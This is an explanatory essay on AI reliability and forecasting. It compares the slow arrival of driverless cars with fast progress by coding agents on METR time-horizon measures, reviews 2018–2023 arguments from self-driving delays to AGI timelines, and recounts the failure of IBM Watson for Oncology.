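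Simulators are limited because they contain only the dangers that their builders or data put into them. Simulated drivers can also be too well behaved. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that simulations fitted to real traffic often get the crash rate wrong because they underestimate rare behaviour. They found that a simple power-law curve with one or two adjustable numbers describes the rare behaviour of both human drivers and self-driving cars, and that using it makes simulated crash rates more realistic. Liu and Feng warn that long, crowded scenes remain difficult to simulate, so many methods handle only short episodes with a few moving objects.

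When one car in a fleet meets something new, the company can also teach all the others, whereas a person learns mostly from their own mistakes. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor questioned why the RAND calculation used only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. At the pace Waymo reached in the second quarter of 2026, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Tesla has also proposed comparing its software's choices with those of human drivers on ordinary journeys to find where the two disagree.

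Large fleets solve the problem of collecting enough data on rare events, but only for companies that already have them. Waymo built up its fleet by starting in suburban Phoenix, where there were fewer kinds of rare events, and adding harder places later. This took years, but the miles driven at each stage provided the data needed for the next.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled riding in one of Google's cars around 2014. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the product was very close.

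Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes "the same amount of work." He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, a system that starts at 90% would need roughly seven to ten years to gain the four more nines that bring it to 99.999%.

Each nine of reliability can take a constant amount of work even though, by the mathematics of rare events, it needs 100 or 1,000 times the miles of the one before. This is possible if a company's fleet and simulations keep growing exponentially, because each nine then takes about the same number of years.

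Karpathy thought the march of nines mattered only where failure has serious consequences, and he included production software, the code a business runs, in that group. A careless line of code can leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he considered the possible harm from software almost unbounded. But he agreed with Patel that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, because nobody has to build a car for every new copy.

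Paul Christiano had argued nearly the opposite in 2023, when he conceded his bets on driverless taxis. He thought people who expected reliability to hold back AI in general were generalizing too much from one example. Even when people do it, driving is known as a job where most minutes are easy and nearly everything depends on staying alert for the few that are not. Drivers make a long series of snap decisions that they cannot check or take back, whereas software engineers can think for an hour, write tests and try again. In many jobs, the exceptional moments are chances to do something especially good, and missing one does little harm.

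Christiano did accept one part of Karpathy's view. He said the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was bigger than he had guessed from the outside, and that he expected to see such gaps throughout machine learning.

### What checking and retrying can do

Suppose a system fails 10% of the time, and someone can always tell when it has failed. If attempts are independent, the chance that three all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Two extra tries therefore raise reliability from 90% to 99.9%, a gain of two nines that would have taken Karpathy's team at Tesla years of work. A car cannot retry in this way because nobody can undo a crash.

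The gain disappears if the conditions fail.

| Situation, with a 10% failure rate per try | Failure rate with up to three tries |
|---|---|
| The check catches every failure, and tries are independent | 0.1% |
| The check misses one bad result in five, and tries are independent | 2.2% |
| Nobody can tell a bad result from a good one | 10% |
| The check is perfect, but the system always fails on the same 10% of tasks | 10% |

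With the imperfect check, almost all the remaining failures are bad results that passed, and removing them takes a better check rather than more tries. Karpathy's example of a security hole is this kind of failure, since a program can pass all its tests and still have one. Christiano's argument is strongest for work where a mistake shows up quickly, such as a program that will not run or a sum that does not add up.

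Real AI systems fall somewhere between the first row and the last. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives its test tasks to a model several times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each try at a mixed task, three tries with a perfect check would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, and no number of tries could raise it above about 67%. If every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success on each try, three tries would raise the rate to 88%.

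Newer models differ a great deal in how consistent they are when they retry a task. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks built from scientific software, found that in 28% of model-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. Google's Gemini had such mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra on only eight. Astra mostly either can or cannot do a task, so retrying adds little, and its users benefit more from learning which tasks it can do.

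### The evidence from coding agents

Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software largely by themselves, offer the best test of the dispute so far. METR estimates each agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. It also reports a stricter horizon for an 80% chance.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) shows that AI agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. Both horizons were doubling about every seven months (204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon). If reliability were a separate obstacle, the 80% horizon should have fallen further and further behind. At these rates, agents would manage a task 80% of the time about 13 to 17 months after they first managed it half the time, a much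 shorter delay than driverless cars had.

An 80% success rate is still far from Karpathy's nines. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to estimate it. He found that METR's data fitted a simple rule well, in which the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task.

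Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks. Success rates like these could make it hard to use agents without supervision, but they improve as the half-life grows. For a task of fixed length, each added nine of reliability requires a half-life ten times longer, or about 3.3 doublings. At the doubling time METR measured in 2025, each nine would take just under two years, not far from Karpathy's pace at Tesla.

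Doublings have since become faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean roughly one nine a year.

Ord's rule turned out to be too simple. It assumes a constant failure rate, which implies an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR had found it to be four to six times shorter. In 2026 Ord concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes later analyses that fitted curves with a declining failure rate. With their values for leading models, gaining a nine of reliability would take about 13 to 20 months at the faster doubling time. All of these figures come from extending the curves well beyond any measured success rate.

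*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) offers another explanation for the apparent decline. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, the agent fails on the hard ones, and the easy ones make up most of the successes at longer lengths. The overall failure rate then seems to fall even if the rate within each task stays constant. GPT-5's results fit this explanation because they split into tasks it always solved and tasks it always failed. Such a split is useful to users, since an agent with a 50% success rate overall may be almost perfectly reliable on a third of the work.

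Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so the early part of the trend overstates progress. The recent gains, however, came at lengths where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

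Those gains have been large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses forecasts made in January, when the best model METR had measured had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Cotra's central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months the next model reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of just over three hours by early June, which expert forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. Faisal reports that by November the leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities are also getting harder to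 measure.

People began to rely on coding agents long before the agents had many nines of reliability. In the interview where he described the march of nines, Karpathy said he used coding agents every day, though he thought they were about a decade away from working like an employee. In November 2026, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On this evidence, Christiano was right that a lack of nines would not keep AI out of software engineering.

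Drivers also supervised unreliable software, since Tesla sold driver assistance for years before it had a driverless taxi. But supervising a car takes as long as driving it, whereas a programmer can often check finished code in much less time than it would take to write. An agent that fails one time in five can therefore still save a lot of work. Karpathy's warning applies to code that nobody checks, and there will be more of it as agents produce more than people can read.

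How easily work can be checked also affects what AI can learn. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to show, and extra attempts at such work help only if someone can recognise a good one. In METR's November tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

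## The argument from driverless cars to general AI, 2018–2023

Between 2018 and 2023, several writers argued from the slow progress of driverless cars that general AI was much further off than its supporters thought. They knew the technology well, and much of what they wrote about the cars was right. But they had to explain why slow progress on cars implied slow progress elsewhere, and each gave a different reason.

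### Deep learning and the predicted winter

On 28 May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, published a blog post predicting an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse because the technology has fallen short of what was promised. The post drew nearly a quarter of a million views, and VentureBeat (2018) republished it. Piekniewski criticized deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on many examples. He thought its weaknesses were easiest to see in driving, because driving was a real job rather than a game or a benchmark.

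Piekniewski also argued that image-recognition networks had gained little from large increases in computing power. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers had since trained image networks with 100 times as much computing power. He concluded that more computing power helped little without about ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much.

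Test cars using Nvidia's equipment could not go ten miles in California without a human taking over. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had spent seconds classifying what was in front of it, when it only needed to avoid hitting it. Piekniewski thought that people swerve first and name the obstacle afterwards, relying on reflexes that evolved over many millions of years. These skills are hard to put into words, so researchers do not measure them or train machines to have them.

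That October, Piekniewski (2018) repeated the prediction in *AI winter* and added that Waymo was nowhere near deploying anything serious. He also expected that Tesla's plan to train its software instead of writing it would fail, like the self-programming computers that enthusiasts had promised in the 1980s. The update mentioned the video game Montezuma's Revenge as something AI had not yet solved, but about a week later he added a note that OpenAI had solved it.

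His claim about size had the widest consequences for AI, and it was wrong. He had based it on an image test on which the best networks already scored close to the maximum, so a bigger network had little room to improve. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models kept improving at a predictable rate as they grew. People had already written the text needed to train them.

Driving was also a poor test of the benefits of larger networks, because a car has to carry its computer. In a comment on Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023), a reader calculated that a Tesla's chip, drawing about 36 watts, used 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. If power use grows in proportion to network size, a network ten times larger would take 6 or 7% of the battery, and one 100 times larger would take about two-thirds. Language models run in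 data centres, where their owners can keep adding chips.

The AI winter did not come either. Piekniewski compared it to a stock-market crash, almost certain to happen eventually but impossible to date, so no particular year could strictly prove him wrong. But he expected it "perhaps sooner rather than later", and more than eight years have passed since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026), a firm critic of the boom, described the start of 2026 as the peak of popular hype, with massive investment still going into AI and robotics.

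The car companies did have a winter. Piekniewski's October update quoted a source at General Motors who told Reuters that nothing was on schedule, and a BMW board member who thought everyone in the industry was growing nervous about wasting billions. General Motors then missed its 2019 date, and Uber, Lyft and Ford all gave up by the end of 2022. The post predicted the industry's next four years much better than the companies' own announcements did.

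Piekniewski was less successful in predicting how cars would learn. In May 2018 he doubted that "a single person on Earth" still believed in end-to-end driving, in which one network goes straight from camera images to steering. Tesla rebuilt its software on that plan in 2024, and some of its cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Piekniewski did like that this approach would let a car react to things without naming them first. His remedy was to train networks to predict everything they would sense next. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of text, so he was looking in a promising direction even though he expected the field to collapse.

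### Driving as a lower bound

In May 2019, Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* made an argument that did not depend on deep learning. It started from a press report that Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was then running Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person, while a machine that can drive need not have general intelligence. So AGI could not come before driverless cars, and if those took until 2049 or later, AGI would take at least as long.

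This is the lower-bound argument, the argument that if AI cannot yet do a task that looks easy, general AI must be even further off. Brooks used it against forecasts that were popular at the time. One survey had put AGI around 2050, the start of Urmson's range. Eighteen experts interviewed for a book by Martin Ford had given an average of 2099, which Brooks thought wildly optimistic. He was one of the 18; he had answered 2200 and later wished he had said 2300.

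A reader objected that Urmson had been describing how driverless cars would spread. In one interview, Urmson had predicted small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. In another, he had expected tens of thousands of driverless cars within about five years. Brooks replied that the reader was reading something into Urmson's words that was not there, and that Urmson plainly meant Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, were 30 to 50 years away.

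The reader had the stronger argument. Americans own nearly 300 million cars and trucks and keep them for well over a decade, so even a perfect self-driving system would take a long time to replace them. The phase-in could therefore last decades even if the technology already worked, and the lower-bound argument depends on when the technology works.

### What the bound can and cannot show

Answering another comment, Brooks restated the argument in general terms: general intelligence is strictly a superset of driving, so it must take at least as long. In symbols, where t is any year:

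date of AGI ≥ date when machines can drive

probability of AGI by year t ≤ probability that machines can drive by year t

If AGI includes driving, both lines are true, but how much they matter depends on the driving forecast. A forecaster who gives machines a 10% chance of driving by 2040 cannot give AGI more than 10% by then. In 2023, Christiano thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that, within ten years, a car would drive as well as a tourist in a random American city. He gave about a 30% chance to transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. His driving forecast would cap that estimate at 80%, so it has no effect on the 30% he gave.

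The inequality also works in reverse. Someone with good reasons to expect AGI by 2035 should expect machines to be able to drive by then. Brooks's argument therefore persuades only people who trust their driving forecast more than their AGI forecast. That was reasonable in 2019, since driving was a specific problem that engineers had worked on for a decade. But any error in the driving forecast, including a misreading of Urmson, carries over to the bound on AGI.

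The errors can be large, because "machines can drive" has several meanings.

| What "can drive" means | Position in December 2026 | What follows for an AGI that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the paying public in a chosen area with nobody aboard to take over | Waymo, near Phoenix, since October 2020 | It could not have come before 2020 |
| Drives anywhere, in any conditions, that a competent person could (Level 5) | Nobody has done it | It has not arrived yet |
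| Has replaced most human drivers | Decades away on Urmson's forecast | Very little, since replacing cars takes decades anyway |

The bound also applies only if AGI must be able to drive. A system that can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts but cannot drive could still count as AGI if only intellectual work matters. Even a definition that covers "nearly all" valuable tasks leaves room for an exception or two, such as driving. Brooks had concluded that AGI was too distant for anyone to say anything sensible about its dangers, but a system that cannot drive could pose many of them.

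Such a system might also do AI research, including research on driving. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that explosive technological change driven by AI would overtake the ordinary development of driverless cars. In that case, when AI can drive depends on when it can do AI research, and a forecast based on car engineers continuing at their usual pace cannot set an upper limit on AI.

Brooks also claimed that driving is a "very low" bound and AGI therefore much harder, which does not follow from logic alone. Christiano doubted that driving was easy. Driving feels easy because evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly to it, and he thought it could be as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder. He noted that this view predated the delays to driverless cars. Roboticists call the general pattern Moravec's paradox, and the opposite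 view, that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy, had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

A public wager gives some evidence about the order in which AI abilities arrive. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed tests in benchmarks, mathematics and two physical tasks. The physical tasks were a robot that could unload a dishwasher about as fast as a person, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles in all the weather and on all the roads that people normally drive in, counting mistakes prevented by a human. AI systems later met the benchmark and mathematics tests, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two physical tests were still unmet when readers later looked back at the list.

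In December 2023 a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked a question that does not depend on whether Level 5 self-driving must come before AGI. If AGI does arrive by 2030 or 2035, how likely was it that nobody would have reached Level 5 by 2023? The poster thought it unlikely, so the absence of Level 5 counted against early AGI. One reply pointed out that twelve years is a long time in AI, since twelve years earlier neither AlexNet nor most of the methods behind the systems of 2023 existed. On that view the absence of Level 5 was unsurprising whether or not AGI comes early, and was only weak evidence against early AGI.

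### Four stalls inside a 0.4% estimate

In June 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used driving as one of several examples of tasks on which AI had progressed more slowly than people expected, so their argument did not require driving to be a lower bound for general AI. Driverless cars had not arrived by the dates predicted for them, and AI had not replaced radiologists. Robots still walked badly compared with people and animals. Biologists mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody had yet built a faithful simulation of it.

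Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took these stalls as a sign that the algorithms needed for AGI might also be slow to arrive. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would have them by 2043, the first of the ten probabilities they multiplied to get 0.4%. In the comments below the essay, Sanders explained this as a 40% chance that no algorithm would by then be able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. He argued that twenty years was not long, that much easier problems were taking longer, and that AI scientists had often been overconfident, though so had some of their critics. He thought figures above 60% were completely reasonable but struggled to justify anything near 100%.

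They were not especially gloomy about the cars. A footnote said that self-driving could succeed commercially within the decade.

Driverless cars also influenced the next probability, a 40% chance that AI would find a way to learn faster than humans do. Treating the affected steps as certain removes all of this influence.

| Steps treated as certain | Resulting chance of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None (the published estimate) | 0.4% |
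| The right algorithms | 0.7% |
| The right algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% |
| Both of those, and AI cheap enough to run | About 10% |

So even a reader who rejects every inference from driverless cars ends up below 2%. The 16% probability given to the running-cost step lowers the total much more, and the seven other steps, such as cheap robots, enough chips and no major war, multiply to only about 10%. Most of the essay's pessimism came from the number of steps, though it was often read as an argument from stalled projects.

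### Christiano's objections

Christiano criticised the estimate at length in the forum discussion where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presented it. He thought they counted the same evidence more than once. They had blamed slow progress on poor algorithms, believed that existing computers were far too weak to match a brain, and used the cars again to argue that machines learn slowly from real-world practice. Any one of these would explain why the cars were late, so he questioned how the delay could be separate evidence for each.

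Suppose there are three possible, independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of existing, and any one of them is enough to stall a car. The chance of a stall is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the car stalls, the chance of each obstacle rises from 30% to about 46%. But if a forecaster then learns that the algorithms were definitely inadequate, that fully explains the stall, and the chance of each of the other two obstacles falls back to 30%. A forecaster who has already blamed the algorithms therefore can't also use the stall as a reason to lower their estimate of learning speed.

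He then used their estimate of the brain's computing power to argue against them. By their figures, he calculated, there was less than a 15% chance that anyone would match a human brain by 2043 with a computer performing 10^17 operations a second. Because driving uses much of what brains do well, he assumed it needs about a tenth of a brain, or 10^16 operations a second. The computers in existing driverless cars performed around 10^14, a hundredth of that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should therefore have been astonished if the cars worked at all. If they expected the cars to fail however good the algorithms were, they could learn nothing about the algorithms from the failure. Success would have been strong evidence that they had overestimated how much computing AI needs.

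Christiano also objected to multiplying the steps. Suppose five factors that affect a project each vary at random around an average. Their total has a 50% chance of being above average, since good results can make up for bad ones, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, or about 3%. He thought AGI resembled the first case, since better algorithms can compensate for scarcer chips. Sanders answered that each probability in the estimate already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that the probabilities for wars and pandemics were the chances that these events would not delay AGI past 2043, not the chances that they would not happen. This resolves the objection that the steps are not independent, but only partly resolves the one about compensation.

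Christiano suspected that some of the probabilities were really estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do every task. He wrote that AI systems could equally point to tasks that people cannot do, but would be wrong to conclude that people cannot produce economic growth. Sanders replied that the paper used the contest's definition of AGI, which was AI that could do nearly all human work at human cost.

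Christiano had moved only a little towards the sceptics after losing his own bets. He had put the odds at about even and the sceptics had put them well below that, so the result did not much surprise either side. He also noted that people in the car industry had thought his driverless car forecast too optimistic, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for transformative AI by 2033 was too low. This contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose whom to respect, although he said he had chosen partly by their record over the previous ten years.

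Other people in 2023 blamed the particular cars. Waymo's laser sensors made the task easier than the one a human driver faces, while the 1.2-megapixel black-and-white cameras that Tesla had used until recently made it harder. On this view, Tesla's difficulties showed little about neural networks. Others replied that self-driving teams still combined many specialised modules and hand-written rules, whereas progress in language was coming from single large networks, and that cars would reach human performance when the teams switched to such networks.

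The history since then fits the camera explanation fairly well and the modules explanation less well. Tesla improved after changing its cameras and moving to a single network, though it also gained data and faster chips. But Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 with the older, modular style of software, so hand-built modules may have slowed the companies down but did not prevent success.

### What Sanders answered

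Sanders called the argument about computing power excellent and said perhaps he should change his mind, but he found himself resisting. Working backwards, he thought their method would have given about a 10% chance that 10^14 operations a second would be enough for driving, though he admitted that his reasoning might be motivated. If someone else had given it a 60% chance, success at that level would favour that person's view by six to one.

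His defence was that the cars had not yet really succeeded. They still struggled with crowded car parks, heavy snow, unmapped routes and unusual situations, such as a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car. They also could not explain why they had done something. He suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%, and that the missing abilities might need vastly more computing. He compared a machine trained endlessly on one route with a person who can drive a new one straight away, and in 2023 he did not expect a Waymo to cope well in a new city, let alone a new country. He agreed that if the cars could generalise as well as people, that would be a big reason to lower the estimate of how much computing AGI needs.

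He illustrated his point about learning speed with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. A computer can simulate a Go board perfectly and easily tell who has won. Driverless car companies had no perfect simulation of a street, and finding out what causes a crash is expensive, so they had to send out fleets and pay people to supervise the cars and label data. After the companies had spent billions of dollars, their cars were still learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do. An early AGI might have the same trouble learning a job like teaching children to swim.

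Christiano agreed that AI learned less efficiently than people, but he did not agree that this would cause a long delay. People learn a new physical skill in tens of hours by building on what they know, and a company can run tens of thousands of copies of a program at once. Even if 10,000 copies learned only ten times faster than one, that would be enough to avoid a long delay. He thought the cars had shown a lack of algorithms that learn the way humans do, and that this was already included in the 60%.

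### The outcomes by December 2026

Sanders did something unusual for a sceptic and listed in advance the driving results that would change his AGI forecast.

| Driving result | Effect on his AGI forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cars and trucks are still not self-driving by 2043 | Strongly down | Undecided until 2043 |
| Driverless taxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations by 2030 | Down | Still struggling with rare situations, three years before the deadline |
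| Taxis are widespread in the United States by 2030, but rare elsewhere, and so are private self-driving cars | None | Closest to the present course |
| By 2030 cars are better than people on many measures, not only crashes | Up | Better on crashes, unproven on most others |
| By 2030 cars quickly learn new places with new signs and rules, and expand across all countries | Strongly up | Quick in new American cities, slow abroad |

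There is plenty of evidence for the second row. Besides the trouble with school buses and construction zones, Brooks describes a Waymo on a steep San Francisco street that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. Brooks was standing in its way. He thinks the car would have endangered the truck driver, whom it had not detected. During a power cut that December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff, and the requests piled up until stationary cars were blocking junctions.

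The last row matters most because Sanders had said that fast learning in new places would be unexpected. In July 2026 Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Eight weeks later its rides were open to the public in three of the four cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

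That is faster than Sanders expected, but people don't learn this way. Waymo announced its plans for Denver about a year before the public could ride there. For its first German city, it planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). An American tourist can hire a car in Germany on the day of arrival. Sanders gave a 75% chance that the tourist would still be the better driver in an unfamiliar city in 2030. Nothing so far makes that look wrong. By his own list, the evidence justifies at most a modest shift towards expecting AGI earlier.

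In 2018 he was certain that self-driving was solvable. He gave a 90% chance that no self-driving cars would be on sale by 2025, and a 90% chance that taxis would come years before private cars. He also expected a slow rollout, city by city. All of that has happened. The footnote's forecast of commercial success this decade is on course if success means a large paid service, and undecided if it means profit.

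Brooks has a mixed record. He predicted no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and there were none. He was also right that the world would not have tens of thousands of driverless cars by 2021. Urmson had hoped to reach that number within about five years, but Waymo had only about 1,500 cars in May 2025. However, Brooks expected autonomy to come within Urmson's time frame only where people had modified the roads, and Waymo's cars drive on ordinary streets in ordinary traffic.

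Brooks had also predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years early, but does not count it as the real thing because remote staff help the cars. He says it is generally believed that they do so every few miles. California counts only about one stop for help every 200 miles, although its count may leave out questions sent from a car without stopping. In January 2026 Brooks also wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying taxis without steering wheels, but by December these taxis were carrying passengers in two Texas cities.

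Two of his forecasts remain open. One is that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities will have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 or so areas during 2027 to prove this wrong by itself. The other is that Level 5 might take until 2049, as he believed Urmson had said.

The lower bound still holds, since as of December 2026 no AI can do everything a person can, including driving. The idea that driving is among the easier human tasks for AI has held up much less well. Coding agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a week, while in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways for driving into construction zones. Brooks never claimed that every intellectual job was harder than driving, but anyone who concluded from his article that AI would affect programmers less than taxi drivers was wrong.

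People kept making the argument with outdated facts. In a discussion of *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, one commenter wrote that self-driving cars were deployed at roughly the same level as five or even ten years earlier. Another replied with a headline that driverless taxi use in California had grown eightfold in a year. The first commenter was still right that the cars were nowhere near replacing human drivers on a large scale.

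The 60% for algorithms and the 0.4% for AGI are both undecided until 2043. If AGI has not arrived by then, the result will favour Allyn-Feuer and Sanders over a forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance by only about two to one. If it has arrived, the result will favour the other forecaster by 125 to one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define AGI strictly, so their forecast would count as a success in many intermediate cases, such as one where AI does nearly all office work in 2043 but still cannot replace a plumber at a plumber's wage. Sanders said the two would have given higher odds to a looser target, such as AI that more than doubles the world's output.

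## IBM Watson for Oncology: a failure of one system

Driverless taxis arrived years late, but IBM's plan to have a computer advise cancer doctors around the world failed, and in 2022 the company sold much of its health business. The system, Watson, had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of text for likely answers. IBM made cancer care its showpiece for Watson in medicine, and by 2017 its Watson health division employed 7,000 people.

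People often confuse two of its cancer projects.

| | Oncology Expert Advisor | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's partner | MD Anderson Cancer Center, Houston | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, New York |
| Intended users | MD Anderson's doctors, then other hospitals | Any hospital that would pay |
| Use with patients | None | More than 50 hospitals had signed up by 2017 |
| Main criticism | Management and purchasing | Training and quality of advice |

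### MD Anderson's $62 million

MD Anderson began working with IBM in 2012 and announced the project in October 2013. The developers wanted software that would analyse the records of patients with leukemia or lung cancer, so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The IBM contract started at $2.4 million and grew through renewals to about $39 million. The hospital also paid the consultancy PwC $23 million for a business plan. When MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016, the hospital had spent more than $62 million, and its doctors were not using the software with patients.

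University of Texas auditors found that six of the seven service agreements had not gone through competitive bidding and that the hospital's information technology department had never approved the project. Fierce Biotech reported that fees were "consistently set just below" the amount that needed the board's approval. But the auditors did not assess whether the software gave good advice. Staff told them that its lung cancer recommendations matched those of experts 90% of the time, and IBM said the pilot was a success and the hospital could have taken it forward.

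Some of the trouble was technical. The developers started with leukemia and later switched to lung cancer. MD Anderson also replaced its electronic records system during the project, and the software did not work with the new one, so some of the information in the software went out of date (Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*). A change of records system could have disabled any program, however capable.

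Lynda Chin, who led the project, described harder problems to the health news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Doctors' notes were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and she said teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought." The project also had too few patients to learn from, because even 10,000 people with lung cancer were not enough to show which small groups respond to which drug. Better software can help read notes, but a shortage of patients would hold back any method that learns from treatment results.

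### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

IBM started selling Watson for Oncology around 2014. It suggested treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. The program then showed its top recommendation, alternatives and treatments to avoid, along with relevant journal articles.

A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering taught Watson for Oncology which treatment to recommend for each kind of patient. The program searched the literature only for articles to support the recommendation. IBM's sales staff, however, suggested that it could find new approaches to cancer care in huge amounts of data.

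STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a colour for each treatment a patient might have after six rounds of chemotherapy failed, although there was little evidence to guide them. In later sessions they would add real patients' records to reinforce what the hospital's doctors preferred to prescribe. The training did not include whether those patients had survived.

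A program that copies specialists' choices cannot detect their mistakes. It also goes out of date unless they keep retraining it. Researchers who wrote knowledge into computers by hand had already faced this problem. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that guidelines for treating metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week, and that the program could not change that fast. After nearly six years of work, it covered only seven cancers.

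Doctors also could not find out why Watson had made a recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, normally used taxanes, a type of chemotherapy drug, only after cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended them for patients whose cancer had not spread, and cited a study of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes.

### The 2018 documents and IBM's defence

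In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health had presented the summer before. IBM specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. The slides attributed the problem to training on a small number of "synthetic", or hypothetical, patient cases. The advice for each cancer reflected the views of a few specialists instead of guidelines or evidence.

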